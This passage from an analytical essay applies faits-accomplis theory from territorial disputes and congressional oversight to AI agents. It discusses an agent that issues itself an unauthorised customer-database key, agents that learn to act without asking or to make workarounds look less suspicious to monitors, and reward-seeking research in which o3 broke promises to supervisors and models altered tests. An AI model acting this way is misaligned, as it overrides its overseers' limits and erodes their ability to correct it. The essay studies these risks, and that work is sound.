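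The other reason is that a taker gains by acting before the defender prepares. An undefended island is easy to take until its owner learns that someone wants it. If the taker opens negotiations, the owner learns this and can send troops during the talks. The owner might promise not to, but it would have a strong incentive to break that promise, because once its troops are on the island it no longer has to concede anything. A taker who bargains first may lose both the deal and the chance to seize the island.

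Threats have difficulties too, which Schelling's distinction between deterrence and what he called "compellence" helps explain. Deterrence aims to stop someone from starting something. The defender sets up its position and waits, leaving the first move to the other side. Compellence aims to make someone do something, such as hand over a province, so the threatener has to act first or at least commit itself to acting.

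A threat meant to force a concession needs a deadline, because otherwise the other side can put off answering forever. It must also specify how much the other side has to give up, whereas "stay where you are" needs little explanation. The hardest part is convincing a state that giving up one mile of territory won't lead to a demand for a second, because the threatener has no easy way to prove it. A seizure avoids these problems because the taker decides how much to take and when, and the victim doesn't have to believe a promise or perform an act of surrender. This fits Altman's finding that seizures are much more common than successful threats.

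### When the defender can see the pattern

An obvious objection is that salami tactics are repeated, and the defender can see the repetition. By the third or fourth slice, it should have raised its estimate of future losses, and a large enough *x* makes retaliation worthwhile however small the latest loss was.

Maass accepts part of this. The more frequent and brazen the moves, the more the taker looks like an opponent with unlimited aims, and rivals already tend to suspect the worst of each other. But he argues that defenders don't always become alarmed, because intentions stay uncertain even when actions are public. Three border incidents could be part of a plan for thirty or three local quarrels. The taker can exploit that uncertainty by disavowing its agents, offering legal arguments and promising to respect some further line. A defender who sees the danger may still fail to act because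 of a recession, a neglected army, disputes at home or a more urgent threat elsewhere.

Russia's record gives some support to both sides. After Russian forces helped detach two regions from Georgia in 2008, the United States flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but did little to punish Russia. After Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions. Crimea looked worse partly because it came so soon after Georgia, but it was also a more flagrant violation because Russia annexed the territory outright. The United States did not try to reverse either change by force. Inkstick's *Beneath the State Part II* notes that Maass's article appeared just before Russia's far larger invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and says the article illustrates why thin slices can last longer than a large, bloody attack.

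Another answer to the objection holds even when the defender isn't confused. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), the political scientist James Fearon modelled a defender who knows everything about its opponent, foresees the entire series and still gives way.

In his model, two states divide a territory. In each period, one state (the taker) sets a new division, and the other (the defender) accepts it or goes to war. War is costly, and chance decides the winner, who gets the whole territory. The odds depend on how much territory each side held in the previous period, so the taker's latest gain doesn't help it if the defender fights immediately. If the defender accepts the loss, it will face a stronger opponent next time.

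Fearon proves that no war occurs as long as the territory is finely divisible, small changes in territory make only small changes in the odds, and neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Under these conditions the taker can always find a slice just small enough for accepting it to be no worse than fighting. In the simplest version, where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the slice taken each period is:

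*c*(1 − *δ*)²

Here *c* is the defender's cost of war, on a scale where holding the whole territory for one period is worth 1. The discount factor *δ* measures how much the states care about the next period compared with this one. If *c* is 1 and *δ* is 0.9, the slice is 1% of the territory, and a defender that starts with half the territory loses all of it in 50 periods without fighting. Doubling *c* would double the slice. With *c* still at 1 and *δ* at 0.95, the slice would be 0.25% and the same loss would take 200 periods.

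A defender that knows territory brings power resists large demands more firmly, but it still accepts a long series of small ones. If the division of territory did not affect the odds of war, the taker in this example would gain 10% at once and then stop. When each gain also shifts the odds, the defender refuses to give up more than 1% in a single period, but the taker never stops.

The taker does not always end up with everything. Suppose gaining ten percentage points of territory raises the taker's chance of winning by only five points. With the same costs and patience, the slices get smaller and the taker's share approaches 70% without passing it. The defender is still fairly hard to beat on its remaining land and values that land enough to fight for it. Fearon calls this defence dominance. Under offence dominance, where small gains change the odds sharply, each concession makes the next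 one harder to refuse, and a state that starts well behind loses everything or nearly everything.

The defender fights when no slice is small enough for it to accept. This can happen because the territory can't be divided, as with an island worth having only whole, or because even a small concession would cause a jump in military power. Fearon's examples of the second case are the near bank of a river that protects a capital, and high ground such as the Golan Heights between Israel and Syria. A patient defender would rather fight with the river still in front of it than give up a narrow strip and then be unable to refuse further demands. In these cases, war follows only if one side would rather fight than live with the existing division; otherwise the border stays where it is.

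Both states would be better off if the taker could bind itself to stop at the river, but once across, it would have reason to demand more. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism behind preventive and pre-emptive wars: bargaining breaks down when a large shift in power is coming too quickly for the parties to adjust. *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* presents a later model in which any shift in power can lead a dissatisfied rising state to act unilaterally if it would lose little enough by doing so, and war is more likely than earlier models had suggested.

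But Fearon's defender has fewer choices than most real ones. It can accept a slice or stake everything on a war, but it can't simply take the slice back. Maass criticises earlier models for leaving out smaller responses like this. Truman's threat to withhold supplies was one, and it was a far smaller burden for him than a war with France would have been. If a defender has an easy and reliable way to undo each change, *r* is small and *v* is close to 1, so even a thin slice may be worth recovering.

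## When the one who acts first is a subordinate

States have no common superior. Britain could not order Argentina to leave the Falklands, so it sent a fleet. An overseer seems to be in a much stronger position because it has formal authority over the agent. A company can delete an AI agent's access key without the agent's agreement, just as a legislature can cut a government agency's budget or rewrite the law the agency works under. By Maass's reasoning, a subordinate's faits accomplis should fail.

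But several people often share authority and may have to agree before any of them can use it. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast showed how the need for agreement can leave an unauthorised change in place even when everyone can see it.

### Three vetoes

McCubbins and colleagues treat a law as a bargain. In the United States a bill normally needs the approval of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the President, so each can block it. (The model leaves out Congress's power to override a presidential veto.) The three want different things and settle on a compromise. An agency then has to carry out that compromise, but it may do something else instead.

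Their diagrams have two dimensions, but one is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a number measures how strict a rule is, and the three parties' ideals are 0, 4 and 10. Each party is worse off the further the rule is from its ideal. The old rule, at 16, is stricter than any of them wants, and they agree to replace it with 5. The agency implements 8.

| Party's ideal | Distance from 5 | Distance from 8 | Wants to restore 5? |
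|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | No |

Restoring 5 would take a new law, which the party at 10 would veto because it prefers 8 to the deal it signed. Better monitoring wouldn't help the other two, who already know what the agency did. The agency only had to pick a policy that one party with a veto preferred to the bargain. It didn't have to threaten or persuade anybody. Any number between 0 and 10 would be just as safe from reversal. If the agency had chosen 2, the party at 0 would have blocked its reversal.

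If an agency strays outside this range, all three parties want to correct it, but they still don't return to 5. Suppose the agency implements 12. The party whose ideal is 10 is then only 2 away from it and will accept nothing below 8, so the new law ends up between 8 and 10. The parties agreed on 5 the first time only because the alternative was 16.

Majority voting would solve the problem in this example, since the parties at 0 and 4 could outvote the third, but it doesn't always work. McCubbins and colleagues describe a three-member legislature deciding two issues, in which a committee controls what comes to a vote. The committee strikes its original bargain with one legislator. After the agency moves the policy, the best bill the committee can pass is a different one, supported by the other legislator. The committee and the first legislator both end up worse off than under their original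 bargain.

Reversal also takes time, and the people who benefit from the new policy can use that time to organise in its defence.

### Making the agency announce and wait

Since correcting an agency afterwards is unreliable, McCubbins and colleagues argue that politicians do better to constrain it beforehand. They can do this most directly by writing into the law exactly what the agency must do, but that fails when the right policy depends on technical knowledge that legislators lack or that keeps changing. The alternative is to control how the agency reaches its decisions.

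Under formal rulemaking, the strictest procedure for American agencies, an agency must announce that it is considering a change and invite comments. Often it must also publish a provisional rule and invite more comments. It then holds a hearing much like a trial, where interested people can cross-examine witnesses. Only then can it issue the rule, with the evidence for it and the reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Meanwhile, the old policy stays in force. Legislators hear about the plan from their constituents and can respond before there is anything to reverse. An approval request similarly gives an AI agent's overseers a chance to respond before the agent acts.

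In this example, notice isn't enough by itself, because once the agency announces that it plans to implement 8, the party at 10 likes the plan and can veto a law forbidding it. McCubbins and colleagues propose that the parties commit themselves earlier, before anyone knows which way the agency will stray. If 8 and 2 look equally likely, the parties at 0 and 10 expect to break even and the party at 4 expects to lose, so if they dislike risk, all three will support a procedure that blocks departures in either direction. The parties can also put many prohibitions into one spending bill, so that each gives up the departures it would have liked in return for protection from the rest.

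Another remedy is to change what happens when nobody acts. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, mention arrangements under which an agency's proposal needs the legislature's explicit approval, so that inaction rejects it. If all three parties had to approve, the party at 0 or the party at 4 could block the move to 8 by withholding consent. The burden of proof can have the same effect. McCubbins and colleagues give the example of American drug law, which keeps a drug off the market until someone proves it safe, whereas a chemical could be sold unless a regulator proved it dangerous.

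### Inspection and complaints

Overseers still have to find out what a subordinate is doing. Lupia and McCubbins distinguish two ways of doing so, using terms from a 1984 article by McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators pay to inspect the agency's work themselves. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they rely on reports from people who already know about that work, such as the businesses and campaign groups that a decision affects.

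Patrols take time, and an overseer who checks everything loses much of the benefit of delegating. Alarms take less of the overseer's time, but the person raising one may exaggerate or lie to get a decision overturned. Lupia and McCubbins conclude that a legislator can still learn from such people if the legislator knows something about their motives.

Alarms work only when the people who notice a change are also the people it hurts. At the parcel company, the staff who looked up customers every day had no reason to complain about the agent's access, while the customers whose records it could read had a reason but no way of knowing about it. The company needs inspections to catch a change like this one, which an administrator found while reviewing old keys.

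An alarm also achieves nothing unless somebody responds to it. McCubbins and colleagues point out that an agency has little to fear from complaints if its overseers can neither undo its decision nor punish it. Hall and Miler (2008) argue that, whatever the procedures, individual legislators still have to decide to step in after an alarm, and that scholars knew much less about those decisions than about the procedures.

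### The Clean Air Act

McCubbins and colleagues test their theory on American air pollution law. In 1970 Congress told the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on air pollution. The law left unclear whether places with very clean air had to stay that clean or could let pollution rise to the national limit. The EPA decided that they could let it rise. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and in 1972 a federal judge ruled that the EPA must reject state plans that let clean air get significantly worse. The Supreme Court split evenly, which left the ruling in force.

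In 1974 the EPA issued rules to carry it out. The rules sorted clean regions into three classes, from those where almost any deterioration was too much to those where pollution could rise to the national limit. The policy became known as prevention of significant deterioration.

According to McCubbins and colleagues, Congress had not intended this in 1970, and the House gained most from it. Many House members represented old industrial districts that feared losing factories to cleaner parts of the country. The new rules made moving less attractive because a new plant in a clean region now faced controls almost as strict as in a polluted one. In 1977, 22 of the 43 members of the responsible House committee came from the industrial Northeast and Midwest. On the Senate's committee, 9 of 15 came from largely rural states such as Wyoming and Idaho, which had more to gain from new factories. President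 Nixon's administration proposed abolishing the requirement.

Congress argued about the policy for five years. A compromise bill died in the Senate in 1976, and the version that passed in 1977 differed little in substance from the EPA's 1974 rules. McCubbins and colleagues conclude that the court had moved policy to a point that the House preferred, and that the House's veto kept it there. The policy lasted, and four decades later Oren (2018) defended it in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration* against critics who thought the country no longer needed it.

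The case is weaker evidence for faits accomplis than it first appears. A court moved first, and the EPA had resisted the change until the court imposed it. The judge need not have been counting on Congress's reluctance to reverse the ruling. The case can still show that a policy may survive its overseers' review even if most of them did not choose it.

Even that depends on what the Senate wanted, and McCubbins and colleagues infer its preferences mostly from the states its members represented and the bills it wrote. Some of its votes fit their account badly. In 1976 Senator William Scott of Virginia proposed that the Act require nothing stricter than the ordinary national standards while a commission studied the question. If only the House's veto kept the policy alive, this proposal should have been popular in the Senate, but it lost 74 to 17. Senators may have seen no point in passing something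 the House would reject, but many of them may have come to accept the policy, or to like it.

### Where the argument weakens

McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the strong form of their conclusion assumes a single round of play. Real agencies come back every year for money and new powers. The party at 10 may be pleased with 8 today, but if it protects the agency now, it can expect little help when the agency moves to 2 on some later question. It might therefore join in reversing the agency, even if that leaves it worse off today. Repetition doesn't guarantee this, since a party that expects the agency to keep favouring it has good reason to keep protecting it.

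The argument also applies only when there is more than one overseer. A single overseer who wants 5, sees 8 and has the power to restore 5 can do so, because there is no coalition to split. They only have to decide whether reversal is worth the trouble. McCubbins and colleagues recognise the President as a milder case. They expect Congress to care more about procedure than the President does, because the President can dismiss the heads of many agencies and issue executive orders without Congress.

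Later critics have mostly attacked the remedy. Asimow (1994) doubts that Congress designed administrative procedures to protect its bargains, in *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits* (the title uses the three authors' joint pen name). Asimow finds no sign of this purpose in the history of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that sets the basic rules for agency procedure, and cites earlier work by Oren as refuting the account of why Congress added procedures to the Clean Air Act. Congress usually explained such additions by saying they would lead to better rules.

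Asimow also thinks the ordinary procedures are badly suited to preserving a bargain. They let a law's opponents comment as freely as its supporters, and the best-organised group when a rule comes up may be the one that lost the original fight. When somebody raises an alarm, the legislators who respond are those in office at the time, who may not care about a deal their predecessors made. These points weaken the claim that procedure keeps policy where the original coalition put it, but they do less to weaken the narrower claim that an agency finds it harder to present anyone with a fait accompli when it must announce its plans.

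Asimow's main concern is cost. If some delay is useful for oversight, the theory seems to imply that more would be better, through extra hearings, impact studies and reviews by other agencies. Asimow urges lawmakers not to add them. McCubbins and colleagues agree that delay burdens everyone, and observe that elaborate proceedings favour established industries, which have the information and can afford the lawyers. A procedure that stops an agency from changing policy on its own will also slow changes that all its overseers want.

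Research on congressional oversight gives some reason to be less pessimistic about its effect after the fact. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, although Congress is not well designed for it. An agency may well change its behaviour after an uncomfortable hearing, without any new law. But such a change isn't the same as restoring an earlier policy, so these findings limit the 1989 argument more than they refute it.

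### A company with three vetoes

Many companies divide authority much as Congress and the President do. Suppose the parcel company requires its product, security and legal teams to all agree before anyone changes how a live system gets its data. The rule has the sensible purpose of stopping one team from breaking something that another depends on.

If the agent had asked for a permanent key to the customer database, security would have refused, and under the rule that one refusal would have blocked the request. Instead, the agent issued itself the key. Six weeks later, security and legal want to delete it, but the product team now relies on it for refunds and delivery notices and refuses to give it up. Under the same rule, the product team's refusal keeps the key in place. No team has changed its mind, and the agent didn't have to know about the rule for this to happen.

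A partial correction is easier. If the key also let the agent delete customer records, which none of the three teams wants, they could quickly agree to remove that power, but the agent would still be able to read every record. Similarly, when the agency implemented 12, the three parties could bring it back only to 8.

A company has remedies that the model leaves out. Security could offer to build an approved route to the data by Friday, which would leave the product team little reason to object. A chief executive could overrule all three teams, which would turn the problem back into one with a single overseer, but only if somebody thought one access key was important enough to raise with the chief executive. The company could also change the rule so that any one team can have an unauthorised change removed, and all three must agree to keep it. Security's objection would then count for as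 much after the agent acted as before.

### When keeping the benefit becomes consent

If the product team keeps using the key, it may start to look as though the company has approved it. The law has long dealt with this question for human agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of an influential summary of American case law, says that an agent has a duty to act only within its actual authority. But the principal (the person the agent acts for) can approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes the definition of ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". A ratified act has the same effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start.

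A principal can ratify an unauthorised act without saying so. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that courts may infer consent when a principal receives the benefit of the act and keeps it. A New York appeals court applied this rule in a 2017 case (Commercial Division Blog, 2017) and found no ratification, because the evidence showed that the supposed principal had received no benefit from the disputed agreement.

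Keeping the benefit counts as ratification only if the principal knows the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, is stricter and requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the act. DeMott illustrates the difficulty with the case of a lawyer who settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered the same amount from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The other side's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court refused to accept that without looking further into the facts, since the client had signed nothing stating that accepting the fund's payment would approve the settlement.

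By this standard, the parcel company's six weeks of convenient refunds do not amount to consent, because nobody with authority over the database knew about the key. Once the administrator finds the key and the company decides to leave it alone, the case for consent is much stronger.

The company may need the key for another week, though, to avoid stopping refunds. The law allows for this too. In one of the Restatement's examples, an agent lends out a principal's money without authority and the borrower goes bankrupt. The principal files a claim in the bankruptcy, but this does not release the agent from liability, because the principal acted only to avoid a loss. French and Belgian law go further and let a principal accept a transaction while expressly reserving its claims against the agent.

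Ratification is only an analogy for most of what AI agents do. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that today's AI agents mostly don't qualify as agents in the legal sense. It is often unclear who the principal would be, since the firm that trained the model, the firm that built software around it and the user all shape what it does. The doctrine also deals largely with a principal's obligations to outsiders, whereas the key is an internal matter.

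The law's treatment of silence is easier to apply to AI agents. In Germany, when an agent makes a contract without authority, the other party can ask the principal whether it approves, and two weeks of silence counts as a refusal. In Belgium, a long silence counts as approval. If a company applied the German rule to its AI agents' unauthorised changes, it would delete the key after two weeks unless somebody approved it. Under the Belgian rule, it would keep the key if nobody objected for long enough.

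## Whether AI agents could learn the strategy

At the parcel company, the product team's veto protects the access key whether the agent issued it by mistake or because overseers tend to leave useful changes alone. The argument that AI agents could come to act for the second reason has four premises:

1. The agent is drawn to some outcome that its overseer would refuse.
2. It can act before the overseer decides.
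3. Overseers often accept what an agent has already done.
4. Training, memory or general knowledge lets the agent exploit this.

"Drawn to" means only that the agent tends to bring the outcome about. The argument needs all four premises. For example, an agent that pursues only what its overseer wants has nothing to gain from a fait accompli, and an agent whose changes never survive gains nothing lasting.

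### The off-switch game

If developers build an agent to serve its overseer, it should have no interest in outcomes the overseer would refuse. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) put this objection to the first premise in mathematical form in *The Off-Switch Game*. In their model, a robot's goal is to produce as much value as possible for a person. It is considering an action whose value the person knows but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

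Suppose the action is worth +4 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot's options are then worth:

- **Acting:** 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1.6
- **Switching off:** 0
- **Asking:** 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4

Asking is best because the person lets the good action through and stops the bad one. A more confident robot should still ask, since if the chance of +4 were 0.9, acting would be worth 2.6 and asking 3.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

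People sometimes choose wrongly, though, and the confident robot would do better to act without asking if the person gave the wrong answer more than about 22% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other beliefs and other kinds of human error. Asking gains the confident robot only 1, so acting would also be better if the delay from asking reduced its payoff by more than 1.

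The robot may also know things that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a person who wants an agent to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent has code that suits one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

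| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks but can't say which code it has, the person should approve only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If the agent runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. So even an agent that shares all the person's goals can have a reason to act without asking. The person would have agreed to this policy beforehand, so it isn't a fait accompli.

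The agent would no longer have this reason if it could tell the person which code it had, because the person could then approve only the matching pairs, for an average of 2. But Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person somewhat more information, or allowing a little communication, sometimes means that the agent asks less often under the best policy.

### When the agent earns its reward by finishing

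Developers can't directly measure what a person wants, so they often train agents on something easier to check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for completing an action, whatever the action is worth to the person, and the person would still refuse with probability 0.4. The agent then gets 1 if it acts now and an average of 0.6 if it asks first.

In the original game, the robot could learn from a refusal that the action was bad, but here a refusal only prevents the agent from finishing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly point out that a robot that treats being switched off as a random event, like a lightning strike, never does better by asking than by choosing the better of its other two options.

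Now suppose the overseer undoes a share *q* of unwanted acts. When that happens, the agent loses its reward of 1 and also pays a penalty *c*. Acting then earns:

0.6 + 0.4(1 − *q*) − 0.4*qc* = 1 − 0.4*q*(1 + *c*)

Asking still earns 0.6, so it wins only if:

*q*(1 + *c*) > 1

Without a penalty, this can't happen, because *q* can't exceed 1. Undoing an act leaves the agent no worse off than a refusal would have. So if the overseer undoes every unwanted act, acting and asking both earn 0.6, and if the overseer misses any, acting earns more. An overseer who undoes half of all unwanted acts needs a penalty above 1, and one who undoes a tenth needs a penalty above 9.

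The 0.4 probability of refusal cancels out of the condition, so the same penalty works however often the person would refuse. But if asking reduces the agent's payoff by *d* and the person would refuse with probability *p*, the condition becomes *q*(1 + *c*) > 1 + *d*/*p*. With *d* at 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.25 when *p* is 0.4, but 3 when *p* is 0.05. An agent whose requests are almost always granted therefore needs the strongest incentive to keep asking.

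The calculation also treats *q* as fixed, but an agent may be able to lower *q* by concealing a change or making other work depend on the change. A larger penalty makes asking more attractive, but it also gives an agent that acts anyway more to gain from avoiding reversal.

### Acting before the overseer decides

Overseers can require approval or withhold a tool, so an agent can't always act first. But it is hard to do this for every action an agent might take.

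The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on restricting the options open to AIs, describes two practical limits on oversight. Checking every action may cost too much, and overseers may respond too late to prevent the damage. Random checks help less when a change takes only a few steps. If an overseer checks one action in ten at random and the change takes three actions, the overseer has about a 73% chance of missing all three. Carlsmith expects faster, cheaper automated oversight to relieve both problems, if overseers can trust the systems doing the checking.

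The second premise is therefore weak for a narrow agent with few permissions and strong for one that controls a whole computer.

### How agents differ from states

The evidence for the third premise comes from states and government agencies, whose opponents often faced a war or a veto if they tried to reverse a fait accompli. Overseers can usually reverse an AI agent's actions more easily, because they control the machines or accounts it uses and can often restore a deleted file from a backup in minutes. By Maass's reasoning, they should reverse even minor losses.

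This is a good reason to expect less acceptance than in territorial disputes, but it applies best to changes that nothing else depends on. Deleting the access key became much more disruptive over six weeks, and nobody can unsend an email. The overseer also has to notice the change and decide that undoing it is worth an afternoon's work. How often people actually undo agents' work would have to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the comparison with states.

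Developers can also retrain the agent, which states can't do to their rivals. Britain could not change the inclinations of Argentina's junta. Evidence on how well such training works is mixed. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes work in which OpenAI trained models for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) and found broad improvements on other tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on others, perhaps because their training data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve. The parcel company probably can't retrain the model, and the developer may never hear about the key.

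An agent has the advantage of speed. Fearon's defender can respond after every slice, but an agent can make dozens of changes while its overseer is away.

The number of copies matters too. If copies of a model overreach in one task out of a thousand, a million tasks will produce about 1,000 unauthorised changes. Most of the people affected will see only one or two, and may sensibly let them go. But a developer who collects reports of these changes can correct every copy with one update.

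The biggest difference may be that an agent need not keep any aim from one task to the next. Russia still benefits from holding Crimea years after taking it. An agent that starts each task afresh gets nothing from a key it issued last week unless it learns that the key exists. Such an agent doesn't meet Maass's fifth condition, that the taker expects the first gain to lead to others, so it has little reason to plan a series of gains.

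Overseers also can't deter such an agent by example, the way the owner of the ten strips might deter a neighbour, because the agent has no record of past reversals. To affect its later behaviour, overseers have to include the reversals in its training, instructions or memory.

### Learning what people accept

Much of the training that turns a language model into an agent is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader (usually automated) scores the results, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more common. A behaviour can become more common even if nobody meant to reward it. In one experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward for an action depended on a hidden measure of its quality, and some actions had a trait that the reward function ignored. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and rarer when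 it tended to accompany bad ones.

The paper describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates changes in a trait to its association with reproductive success. Here, reward replaces reproductive success. The experiment used a table of actions, which is far simpler than a language model, but the same mechanism could spread a habit of acting first. If agents that skip the approval request finish more tasks, training will favour skipping it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

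Graders usually score an agent when its task ends, but people accept or reverse its changes days or weeks later, so this kind of training can't reward the agent for having them accepted. However, a grader that checks only whether the invoices went out gives full marks regardless of how the agent sent them. For the agent, this is the same as having an overseer who never undoes anything, so *q* is zero. If developers later penalise the overreach they find, *q* rises for the kinds they can detect but may stay at zero for the rest.

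An agent with memory has another way to learn. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes how an agent could find out which actions its monitors block. While building a research tool, the agent runs into a permissions problem and tries a workaround, which a monitor stops. If it can remember what happened, it learns that its next attempt needs to look less suspicious. The agent would then be acting like Schelling's child edging into the water, although it would only be trying to finish its work.

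An agent might not need even this, because language models learn from human writing, which includes the advice that it is easier to ask forgiveness than permission. That writing also includes many warnings against following the advice, so knowing about the strategy doesn't give an agent a reason to use it.

### Reward-seeking as a motive

One possible reason is reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines this as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because, when the grader rewards helpfulness, a model that aims to please its grader behaves the same as one that aims to help its users.

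The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete a coding task.

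| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. Harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, showed a similar pattern. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or the law, while their choices in conflicts among users, leadership and the law changed much less.

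This supports the first premise. A model that breaks a promise to its supervisor because it expects a reward for finishing resembles the agent in the second calculation, which earns 1 for finishing whatever the person wants.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by altering the tests. One shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so the training seems to have taught the models something broader than how to alter tests.

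It is less clear how common this is. The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and o3 is now an old model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. That could mean that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, or that the belief training worked less well on Olmo, since Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get reliable results and warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to suggest that reward-seeking becomes more likely with more diverse training tasks, which might explain the difference if OpenAI trained o3 on a wider range of tasks.

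Even a strong reward-seeker may have no lasting motive. Redwood Research uses the broader term "fitness-seekers" for AIs whose motives centre on performing well in training and evaluations. Its essay gives several reasons to think them less dangerous than an AI with a long-term plan. Many care only about their current task. One copy would readily report another if that earned it a reward. They are often easy to satisfy, and people tend to notice their misbehaviour because these AIs can't wait for a better opportunity. An agent like this might issue itself a key to finish the invoice job and then have no further interest in the key.

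A second essay, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes something even less unified. Its author, who worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, suspects that the models made their work look successful because of a jumble of learned habits, not a coherent goal or deliberate sabotage. The author thinks unauthorised steps, such as using the wrong access keys, probably have a similar cause.

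The essay on fitness-seeking also explains how short-sighted motives could become lasting ones. One copy might acquire a long-term aim by chance, or because somebody gave it a very ambitious task, and pass it to other copies through memory files, messages or shared code. Long-term aims may spread more easily than short-term ones, because a copy with a long-term aim has a reason to recruit others. Developers could also encourage patience by accident. If they train against all the misbehaviour they notice, the motives that survive will include those that lead a model to avoid notice. Redwood Research is especially concerned about a model that wants to be the one doing the work. Such a model might hide other copies' misbehaviour to avoid being withdrawn, and would presumably also benefit from making itself hard to replace.

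The o3 experiment can't show whether any of this has happened. Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. They also warn that reward-seeking may be hard to train away, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as a model with the intended goals. There is good evidence that training made one model put satisfying its grader above doing what its developers wanted, but the case that a model could have a motive that lasts from task to task is still based on speculation about future systems.

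### Four explanations for the same act

The parcel company's log shows that the agent issued itself a key with no expiry date. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **Error.** The agent took the customer database to be part of its job.
- **Overreach in pursuit of the task.** The agent had enough information to tell that the database was off limits, but it needed access to check the fix.
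- **A learned habit of acting first.** Training had favoured agents that don't stop to ask, and this one would have skipped the request even if approval had been easy to get.
- **A planned series of gains.** The agent issued the key partly for the access it would provide later.

The missing expiry date seems to point to a plan, but it may just be the system's default setting. A single incident rarely settles the matter. It would be more informative to run the agent many times and change one circumstance at a time:

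| Explanation | If reversal becomes much more likely | If an approved route is just as quick | After the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | No change | May take either route | Gives up the key when told |
| Overreach for the task | Little change, since it needs the key only briefly | Takes the approved route | Leaves the key unused |
| Habit of acting first | Little change until retraining | Often still acts without asking | Leaves the key unused, but acts first on unrelated jobs |
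| Planned series | Asks, or chooses a change that is harder to undo | Still prefers the key | Uses the key again or makes it harder to remove |

A planned series of faits accomplis would amount to salami tactics. An honest mistake is not a fait accompli, and neither is an agent exceeding its authority to complete a task, if it would have done so however the overseer responded afterwards.

The habit is harder to classify, because an agent acting from habit may not estimate how this particular overseer will respond. But the habit would probably not have formed if training had regularly reversed and penalised such acts. Because the agent's behaviour depends on past acceptance, it can work like a fait accompli even if the agent expects nothing in particular from the administrator who finds the key.

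Asking the agent why it acted won't reliably distinguish between these explanations. Højmark and colleagues note that models can act on beliefs about their graders without mentioning those beliefs in their written reasoning. Some models also recognise a stated preference as a test and adjust their behaviour.

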